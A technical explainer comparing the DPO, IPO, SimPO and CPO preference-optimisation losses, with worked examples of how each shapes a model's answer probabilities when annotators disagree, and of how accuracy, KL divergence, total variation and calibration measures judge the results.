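# Accuracy and distributional fidelity in preference optimisation: DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO compared

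## What accuracy and distributional fidelity measure

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone has marked one response as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) are loss functions that use these comparisons directly to adjust the model's probabilities. Developers mostly judge the outcome by some form of accuracy. Distributional fidelity instead measures how closely the model's probabilities match a distribution chosen in advance, such as the spread of answers in a survey.

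Suppose 70% of people answer A to a question and 30% answer B. One model gives A a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.99. Both models get the same score on a test that records only the most probable answer, because that answer is A for both. But when sampled repeatedly, the first model returns B about 30% of the time and the second about 1% of the time.

### From text prediction to preference pairs

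A language model is a probability distribution over responses. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) · π(t₂ | x, t₁) · …

Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, which complicates many of the measurements below. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.

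A model pretrained on large amounts of text can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example prompts with good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the loss, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect comparisons. Researchers sample two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, ask people which is better, and label the winner chosen and the loser rejected. The prompt and its two labelled responses form a preference pair. DPO and IPO measure how far the policy has moved from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, while SimPO and CPO have no reference model in their losses.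 Most pairs record only which response won. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the vast majority of datasets either rely on a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict, so a narrow majority looks the same as a unanimous vote.

The standard account of where such verdicts come from is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a score r and makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the difference in scores:

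P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores mean a 50% preference, a lead of 0.85 means 70%, and a lead of 4.6 means 99%. This is a strong assumption. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model fixes the share who prefer A to C at 77.8%, as Zhang and Ranganath point out in *Preference learning made easy* (2025), but real people's preferences need not follow this pattern. The score difference also doesn't distinguish one judge who chooses A 70% of the time from ten judges of whom seven always choose A and three always choose B. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that a single score per response merges conflicting viewpoints into one.

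### Three kinds of accuracy

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Chen and colleagues score each response by its raw probability. Reward accuracy, an alternative for DPO models, scores it by how much that probability has grown relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.10, and training moves them to 0.04 and 0.08. The pair now counts as correct by reward accuracy, although the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected response. Chen and colleagues also found that normalising for length changed the result. On the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, Zephyr 7B, an open model trained with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly by raw probability and 54% by length-normalised probability.

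Answer accuracy is the share of questions with a fixed list of answers on which the model's most probable answer matches the label. The label may be the factually correct answer or the answer chosen by a majority. If the labels are majority answers, a model that assigns the majority's answer a probability of 0.51 on every two-answer question has perfect accuracy.

Win rate measures how often a judge, human or machine, prefers the model's response y to a baseline's response y′. It is the average of P(y preferred to y′ | x) over prompts x and over samples from both systems. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, apart from order-preserving rescalings of the preference probability, this is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences and how often the model produces each response. Preference accuracy on stored pairs does not respect both, because the model might almost never write the responses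 in those pairs. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy and win rate rose together during training while the policy was close to the reference model, but moved in opposite directions once it had moved too far away.

Win rate depends on the model's probabilities, but a faithful model has no advantage. Win rate is an average over the model's own responses, so shifting probability towards the most popular response raises it. In the 70–30 question, against a baseline that always answers B and with ties counting as half a win, the 0.70 model matches the population exactly but has a win rate of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for the 0.99 model.

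### Measuring the distance between distributions

Let P be the target distribution and Q the model's distribution over the same answers. The most common measure of the gap between them is KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, as they are for the human split and the 0.70 model. The divergence from the human split to the 0.99 model is 0.7 ln(0.70/0.99) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.01), or about 0.78 nats. Answer B contributes 1.02 nats and answer A contributes −0.24.

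KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log (Q(y) / P(y)) weights each answer by the model's probability instead of the target's, and for the 0.99 model it comes to 0.31. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, respondents split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three answers, and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The forward direction, KL(P‖Q), is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten gives. The reverse direction, KL(Q‖P), is only 0.12. The reverse direction is barely affected by missing answers, while in the forward direction one near-zero probability can outweigh good agreement on all the other answers. Reinforcement learning generally uses the reverse direction because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains, estimating it takes only samples from the policy.

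Entropy, H(Q) = −Σ Q(y) log Q(y), measures how spread out a single distribution is. It does not depend on which answers get the probability. If people split 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, a model that gives A 0.30 and B 0.70 has the same entropy but the wrong majority answer.

Total variation, TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, is the smallest amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is easy to read and never exceeds 1. Differences on rare answers add little to it, and in Wu and Bodhwani's case it is just 0.1. It also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so moving 0.3 from "strongly agree" to "agree" gives the same value as moving it to "strongly disagree".

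The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying each amount moved by the distance it travels. For ordered options one step apart, it is W₁ = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, where F(k) and G(k) are the shares that P and Q place on the first k options. On a five-point scale, the two moves just mentioned give distances of 0.3 and 1.2. The formula assumes that adjacent options are equally far apart, and it has no meaning for options without an order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore uses total variation for unordered answers, which is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which all moves between options have the same length.

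The choice between Wasserstein distance and total variation can change the conclusion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) sampled models' answers to 59 economic questions from a Pew survey and compared them with the public's. Models without post-training came closer to the public's answers than a uniform guess did in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation.

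The remaining measures compare probabilities with individual outcomes. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the probability the model gives to A and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. (Some authors sum over all the options, which doubles the score for a two-way question, as *RCProb* (2026) warns.) If a share p of people choose A, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term measures disagreement among people, which no model can remove, so a poor Brier score alone is not enough to tell whether the model is bad or the public is divided.

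Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Calibration error misses errors that cancel within a bin. For example, if half of a set of questions split 90–10 for A and half split 50–50, a model that gives A 0.70 throughout has zero calibration error, because 70% of the individual answers are A, but it is off by 0.20 on every question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the related problem that predicting the base rate can give better calibration than a real attempt at the question. It recommends reporting the Brier score and the logarithmic score alongside calibration.

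| Measure, on questions where people split 70–30 | 0.70 model | 0.99 model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy, majority as label | 100% | 100% |
| Win rate against a baseline that always answers B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| KL, human split to model (nats) | 0 | 0.78 |
| KL, model to human split (nats) | 0 | 0.31 |
| Entropy (human split: 0.61 nats) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Total variation; also Wasserstein, with two answers | 0 | 0.29 |
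| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ECE, individual answers as labels | 0 | 0.29 |
| ECE, majority answer as label | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Accuracy cannot separate the two models because it depends only on how they rank the answers. When each person's answer is scored separately, a model that ranks A first is right 70% of the time, whether its probability for A is 0.51 or 0.99. The expected Brier score and expected log loss are both lowest only at q = 0.70. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Its expected value is H(P) + KL(P‖Q), and H(P) does not depend on the model, so lowering expected log loss is the same as lowering the forward KL divergence. Scoring rules like these, for which only the true probability gives the best expected score, are called strictly proper.

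The guarantee holds on average, not for each vote. The 0.99 model gets the better score whenever a respondent picks A, which happens seven times in ten. Levy (2025) makes the same point with a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. A forecast of 1/6 for a six is correct, but no single roll gives it a perfect score. Telling the two models apart takes many respondents or many questions.

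The last two rows of the table point in opposite directions, and the effect is not confined to arithmetic. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed. When the human vote shares were treated as a model's predictions and scored against the majority label, they had an accuracy of 1.00 and a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, had a calibration error of 0.14. Rescaling its confidence cut that error to 0.03, but its average total variation from the human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Calibration against the correct answer is a sensible test for questions of fact, but for questions of opinion with a majority label it favours overconfidence.

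### Which distribution to match

Human answers are the most obvious target for questions of opinion, but one has to specify which people's answers. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one split 80–20 and the other 20–80. A model that swaps the two distributions matches the overall 50–50 split exactly but is wrong about each group by 0.6 in total variation. The result also depends on how one measures the model's distribution. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had the post-trained Olmo 32B answer as individual respondents, its average total variation from the public was 0.43. When they asked it to state the percentages, the figure was 0.19. The base version scored 0.27 and 0.22, so it was closer to the public than the post-trained version under the first method but further away under the second. Matching human answers is also not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues remark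 that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it half the time.

Studies of drift use the reference model as the target. A small KL divergence from it means that training has changed the model's probabilities little, which is reassuring only if the reference model's probabilities were good.

A third target comes from theory. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that DPO set out to simplify, maximises expected reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives the solution by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to

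π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the best policy is π_opt itself. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and a share s of people prefer A to B, the odds of A against B under π_opt are, as Chen and colleagues show, the reference model's odds multiplied by (s/(1 − s)) to the power 1/β.

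For the 70–30 question with an evenly split reference model, the optimum at β = 1 gives A a probability of exactly 0.70, which matches the human split. At β = 0.1 it gives A 0.9998. A policy that reaches this second optimum is 1.93 nats from the human split, measured as KL(P‖Q), whereas the untrained reference model was 0.08 nats away. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty keeps the probability of every response the reference model could give above zero, and treats this as protection against collapse, but at β = 0.1 answer B keeps a probability of only 0.0002.

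Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem in general either. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.90, the optimum at β = 1 is 0.95. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this distortion to the reference model's own bias and shows that replacing the KL penalty with other divergences of the same family does not remove it.

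## How the four loss functions work

Each of the four losses depends on how probable the policy makes the chosen response, y_w, and the rejected response, y_l. (The letters stand for winner and loser.) Let m be the gap between their log-probabilities:

m = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

Let m_ref be the same gap under the reference model, and let h = m − m_ref be the change since preference training began. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so h starts at zero for every pair, while m can start at any value. DPO and IPO depend only on h. CPO uses m and adds a second term. SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response before comparing them.

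### DPO

After supervised fine-tuning, RLHF needs two more training stages, in which developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues considered this procedure complex and often unstable, and looked for a way to reach the same optimum from the stored pairs alone.

They started from π_opt, the optimum of the KL-penalised reward objective. Taking logarithms of its formula and solving for the reward gives

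r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so estimating it is very expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) depends on nothing but the prompt. In the difference, β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

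r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The right-hand side is βh with the optimal policy in place of the current one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that y_w wins is therefore σ(βh) at the optimum. DPO adjusts the policy so that this formula gives the recorded labels the highest possible probability, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

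L_DPO = −log σ(βh)

Dropping Z(x) involves no loss of generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a term that depends only on the prompt to a reward function changes neither the preferences it predicts nor its optimal policy. They also prove that adding such a term can turn any reward function into exactly one function of the form β log(π/π_ref).

The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight β · σ(−βh). The factor σ(−βh) is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, currently assigns to the rejected response being the better one. It starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the policy learns to prefer the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without this factor, and the resulting model repeated the word "when" for line after line on a forum-post summarisation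 task.

The loss has only one setting, β, which Rafailov and colleagues set to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. With a β of 0.1, large changes in the policy count as weak preferences. For σ(βh) to reach 70%, h must be 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 4,800.

### IPO

If every label for a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the fact that, under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximise the log-odds of being preferred. On that scale, raising the probability of being preferred from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and no finite KL penalty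 can balance them.

Small samples make this a practical problem. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time. With a single label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF has some protection, because a separately trained reward model underfits such labels and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks that protection.

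Their remedy replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. ("Identity" in the method's name refers to leaving this probability untransformed.) The policy then maximises its average probability of being preferred to a response from μ, the policy that generated the data, minus τ · KL(π‖π_ref). The setting τ has the same role here as β in RLHF. The optimum has the same form as before, with the probability of beating μ as the reward, so at the optimum any two responses y and y′ satisfy

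h(y, y′) = [P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ)] / τ

Nobody observes these probabilities directly, but single labels can stand in for them. Each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the label is 1 and the error is (h − 1/τ)². With the loser first, the label is 0 and the error is h². The average of the two errors is, apart from a constant, the squared distance from the midpoint between 0 and 1/τ:

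L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The gradient is proportional to the distance between h and the target 1/(2τ). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one when h is below the target, and lowers it when h is above.

No value of τ is standard for language models, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tried 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for their IPO baseline, which correspond to targets of 50, 5, 1 and 0.5 nats. With a target of 50 nats, the odds of the chosen response grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, but with a target of 0.5 nats they grow by a factor of only 1.65, so one learns very little from knowing that a model was trained with IPO without also knowing τ.

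The target is also the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal on pairs with a small true difference in quality and weakens it on pairs with a large one. Because the target is a change from the reference model, reaching it does not guarantee that the policy ranks the two responses correctly. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response the higher probability. With τ = 0.1, a rejected response that starts out 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one ends up about 7 times as probable.

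### CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Supervised fine-tuning on human translations limits a model to the quality of those translations and gives it no examples of what to avoid. They therefore collected three translations of each source sentence: one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model, ALMA. Two automatic scorers rated all three. They used the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one, though the worst was often a good translation with a small flaw.

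DPO could have used these pairs, but it runs a second model alongside the policy, which Xu and colleagues say doubles both the memory and the processing time. They removed the second model by assuming a uniform reference, meaning one that gives every response the same probability. Then log π_ref(y_w | x) equals log π_ref(y_l | x), m_ref is zero, and h becomes m:

−log σ(βh) = −log σ(βm)

Using a uniform reference changes the objective as well as the amount of computation, because the loss no longer refers to the starting model. In the RLHF objective, KL(π‖π_ref) with a uniform reference equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty for leaving the starting model becomes a bonus for spread-out probabilities.

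Xu and colleagues justify this step by proving that the loss with a uniform reference is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that DPO's reference model is an ideal policy that gives every chosen response a probability of 1, whereas real reference models give any particular long text a tiny probability. Taken literally, the assumption also gives the rejected response a probability of zero, which makes the theorem's constant infinite. The theorem is therefore weak support for expecting CPO and DPO to behave alike, although Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, the manual page for CPO in the training library TRL, describes CPO as a general approximation to the DPO loss.

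CPO then adds a likelihood term, which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

L_CPO = −log σ(βm) − λ log π(y_w | x)

Xu and colleagues derive CPO's likelihood term from a constraint that the policy stay close to the distribution of chosen responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but neither probability separately. If both probabilities fall tenfold, their ratio stays the same and so does the loss. In CPO, the likelihood term adds 2.3λ to the loss when the probability of the chosen response falls tenfold.

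Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1 and λ to 1, and at these values the likelihood term dominates the gradient. Training lowers the likelihood of the rejected response with a weight of β · σ(−βm), which is never more than 0.1, and raises the likelihood of the chosen response with that weight plus λ, which is never less than 1. Removing either term made the translations worse, so the small push away from rejected translations still mattered.

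### SimPO

When a model writes a response, there is no reference model involved. Meng and colleagues saw this as a mismatch in DPO, which trains on changes relative to a reference model although the model's own probabilities determine what it writes. They found that among training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its reward, almost half had a lower average log-probability per token for the chosen response than for the rejected one. SimPO uses that average directly as its score:

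L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

|y| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by it matters because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and a rejected response has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −180 and −100, so m is −80, even though the chosen response is more probable per token. CPO's preference term counts this pair as badly misranked and applies 99.97% of its maximum pull. DPO starts at 50% because its reference model has the same gap. SimPO scores the chosen response higher by β × 0.1, and with β = 2 and γ = 1 it applies 69% of its maximum pull.

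Without length normalisation, the model can only rank a longer preferred response above a shorter rejected one by making long responses much more probable. Meng and colleagues measured this effect with the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability, which would be zero if length made no difference. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because the reference model's log-probability also drops with length, so subtracting it cancels part of the length effect.

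The other addition is γ, which Meng and colleagues call the target reward margin. It shifts the loss so that a pair counts as poorly learned until the chosen response leads by γ in reward. The required lead is γ/β in nats per token. If β = 2 and γ = 1, the lead is 0.5, so the typical token of the chosen response must be 1.65 times as probable as the typical token of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling even after the lead passes this target. Raising γ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the model's likelihoods well calibrated, but they left the question to future work.

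DPO also has an implicit margin. Since βh = βm − βm_ref, the DPO loss equals CPO's preference term with a margin of βm_ref subtracted from βm, and this margin varies by pair. If the reference model already favours the chosen response, DPO requires a larger gap to reach the same loss. CPO's preference term has no margin, and SimPO uses the same margin for all pairs, measured per token.

SimPO's gradient divides each response's contribution by its length, so long responses do not dominate as they can in DPO. The weight on each pair is σ(γ − d), where d is the difference between the two scores. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, although their own best settings for γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. In a later run with better labels, they used β = 10 and γ = 3.

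Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate (between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶), varied training data and the tendency of large models not to forget. They concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still write degenerate text. They also found that, without a reference model, SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO. These savings are much smaller than the halving that Xu and colleagues' argument implies.

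### How the pull fades

The losses differ most in their effect on a pair the model has already learned. The table assumes two 100-token responses to which the starting model assigns equal probability, so m and h are equal. It gives the pull towards the chosen response as a percentage of its initial strength, with β = 0.1 for DPO and CPO, β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO, and τ = 0.1 for IPO.

| Gap between log-probabilities (nats) | DPO, and CPO's preference term | SimPO | IPO |
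|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 76% | 97% | 0% |
| 10 | 54% | 94% | −100% |
| 20 | 24% | 88% | −300% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 68% | −900% |

The gradients of the three logistic losses shrink as the gap between the two responses grows, but they never change sign. On a pair that always carries the same label, the gap therefore keeps widening for as long as training lasts. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes the end point for DPO as an infinite log-ratio between the two responses. In practice, a limited number of training steps and a small learning rate keep the gap much smaller, so the final probabilities depend on these settings as well as on the loss. Pairs with conflicting labels also produce opposing gradients, which can give the logistic losses a minimum at a finite gap.

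IPO's gradient shrinks to zero as a pair's margin reaches the 5-nat target. If training on other examples moves the margin past the target, the squared loss pushes it back, more strongly the further it has gone. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) identifies this as what keeps the policy's log-ratios near those of the reference model, and notes that the minimum of the DPO loss lacks this property.

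SimPO's gradient shrinks slowly here because the responses are long. A gap of 50 nats over 100 tokens is 0.5 nats per token, which is exactly the margin set by γ. If the responses were 10 tokens long, the same total gap would be 5 nats per token, and the gradient would be close to zero.

### Why β is not comparable across losses

In DPO's objective, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and in the loss it multiplies the change in total log-probability relative to that model. In CPO, β multiplies the total log-probability itself, so it no longer sets a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger β also strengthens CPO's preference term relative to its likelihood term when λ is fixed.

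SimPO's β multiplies the average log-probability per token, so on a response of 100 tokens its usual value of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.02, a fifth of DPO's 0.1. The two multipliers are equal at 20 tokens. SimPO's β also changes the effect of γ, because the required lead in average log-probability is γ/β. When Meng and colleagues moved from β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4 to β = 10 and γ = 3, the required lead fell from 0.56 to 0.3 nats per token.

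Some papers, such as *Margin Adaptive DPO*, write IPO's τ as β. In IPO, a larger β means a smaller target, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Copying a β from one loss to another therefore doesn't hold anything constant, so a fair comparison has to tune each loss separately.

### Differences between papers and software

Papers also scale the IPO loss differently. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply it by τ, while Meng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues leave this factor out. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts β inside the square, as (βh − ½)², which equals β² · (h − 1/(2β))². All three versions have their minimum at the same h. But when τ or β is 0.1, their gradients at the start of training are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 0.1. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the initial steps would be a hundred times larger in the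 second version than in the third. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps, which removes most of this difference unless IPO is added to another loss.

The names CPO and SimPO can be confusing because training libraries combine the two methods. Hugging Face runs SimPO inside its CPO trainer, where the user has to select the SimPO loss and set the weight of the likelihood term to zero. It also offers CPO-SimPO, which combines SimPO's score with CPO's likelihood term. In Swift, another training library, the likelihood term has a default weight of 1 even for SimPO, so selecting SimPO with the default settings actually runs the combination. The default margin γ also differs between libraries, at 1.0 in Swift and 0.5 in PyTorch's *SimPOLoss*. Results reported for "CPO" or "SimPO" are hard to interpret without the weight of the likelihood term, because only that term directly supports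 the probability of the chosen response.

The table lists the losses as their original papers define them.

| Loss | Reference model | Length normalisation | Finite target for a single pair | Likelihood term | Usual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | None | No | β = 0.1 |
| IPO | Yes | No | h = 1/(2τ) | No | No standard τ; Meng and colleagues tried 0.01 to 1 |
| CPO | None | No | None | Yes | β = 0.1, λ = 1 |
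| SimPO | None | Yes | None; γ only shifts the curve | No | β = 2 to 2.5, γ = 0.3 to 1.6 |

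## What each loss does to a question on which people are divided

When people disagree about a question, answer A is the chosen response in some of its preference pairs and answer B in the others. The two kinds of pair pull the policy in opposite directions, and training settles where the pulls balance. If there are only two possible answers, we can calculate that point exactly for each loss.

### Two answers and a split vote

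Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A, the rest prefer answer B, and each vote enters the training data as one preference pair. Both answers are one token long, such as "Yes" and "No", and the model never gives any other answer. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and training runs until the average loss stops falling. Later parts of this section relax some of these strong assumptions.

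Let s = log π(A) − log π(B) be the policy's log-odds for A, so that π(A) = σ(s). The gap m is s for a vote for A and −s for a vote for B. Because the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the change h equals m.

For DPO, the average loss over the votes is

−p log σ(βs) − (1 − p) log σ(−βs)

Its derivative with respect to s is β(σ(βs) − p), which is zero when σ(βs) = p. The optimum is therefore

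s = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

For IPO, a vote for A sets a target of 1/(2τ) for s, and a vote for B sets a target of −1/(2τ). The value that minimises the average squared error is the average of the two targets, weighted by their votes:

s = (2p − 1) / (2τ)

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives a version of the IPO loss that trains on vote shares directly and scales the target by the same factor, 2p − 1. Neither IPO's optimum nor DPO's depends on whether the votes are collected one by one or as a percentage.

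SimPO's length normalisation has no effect on one-token answers, but its margin γ complicates the balance. The pulls are equal when p · σ(γ − βs) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + βs). Writing z for exp(βs) turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)z² − (2p − 1)e^γ z − p = 0

Its positive root z gives s = log(z)/β. If γ is zero, z = p/(1 − p), and SimPO has the same optimum as DPO with the same β.

CPO's preference term contributes the same derivative as DPO. Its likelihood term is the log loss of the policy on the votes, which contributes λ(σ(s) − p). The optimum solves

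β(σ(βs) − p) + λ(σ(s) − p) = 0

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but its root is easy to find numerically. The preference term alone would push s to DPO's optimum. Because log loss is strictly proper, the likelihood term alone would bring π(A) to exactly p. At the usual settings the likelihood term is much stronger, so π(A) ends up close to p.

The table gives the results when 70% of people prefer A.

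| Loss and settings | Log-odds s | Probability of A | KL, human split to model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 8.47 | 0.9998 | 1.93 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| CPO, β = 0.1, λ = 1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.001 |

A is the most likely answer from all four models, so they have the same answer accuracy. But the DPO model gives B about once in 4,800 answers, and the SimPO model gives it about once in three. Even the IPO model is further from the human split than the untrained reference model, which is 0.08 nats away.

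### Why the DPO policy is so extreme

At DPO's optimum, σ(βs) is 0.70, which is the share of people who prefer A. Reading the policy as a reward model, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest, therefore recovers the vote share exactly. The policy itself is extreme because DPO multiplies its log-odds by a β of only 0.1 before comparing them with the votes.

CPO shows the reverse pattern. Its policy gives A a probability of 0.72, but the implied preference, σ(βs), is only 0.52, which would suggest that people are almost evenly split. The same model can therefore score well or badly on a calibration test, depending on whether the test uses the implied preference or the answer probabilities.

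Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, interpret β as how sensitive people's choices are to differences in reward, and note that a single fixed value assumes that every annotator is equally decisive in every comparison. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, the optimum raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the model gives it 99.9999% of the time.

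Such high powers also amplify noise in the votes. If people are evenly split and ten of them vote, the result is 6–4 or more lopsided about three times in four. At β = 0.1, a 6–4 vote is enough to give the winner a probability of 0.98. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that policy optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor when the reward is learned. (It writes the KL penalty with 1/β, so its large β corresponds to a small β here.)

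Setting β to 1 would remove the sharpening here, but whether that is desirable depends on why people disagree. If A is the correct answer and each annotator has a 30% chance of making a mistake, 0.9998 is a better probability for A than 0.70. Slocum and colleagues defend some sharpening on these grounds. In the dataset they used, HH-RLHF, which contains judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, a low β works like a majority vote that filters out the errors. But the loss cannot distinguish such errors from real differences of opinion, because both appear in the data as conflicting labels.

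### How much comes from the settings

The gap between DPO and IPO in the table is mostly a difference in settings. When the policy is still close to the reference model, a second-order expansion of DPO's average loss gives

log 2 − (2p − 1)βs/2 + (βs)²/8

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Tang and colleagues' interpretation, in which the linear term rewards a larger gap between the responses and the quadratic term holds the policy near the reference model, much as a KL penalty would. Together, the two terms are minimised at s = 2(2p − 1)/β, which is IPO's optimum with τ = β/4. Dropping the higher-order terms from DPO therefore gives IPO.

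By this conversion, IPO at τ = 0.1 corresponds to DPO at β = 0.4, and on the 70–30 question the probability of A is 0.88 under IPO and 0.89 under DPO. IPO at τ = 0.025 gives 0.9997, almost the same as DPO at β = 0.1. Consistent with this, *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which losses in this family reach similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference model, but at different best settings. The two losses differ more when people are close to agreement, because logit(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, while 2p − 1 never exceeds 1.

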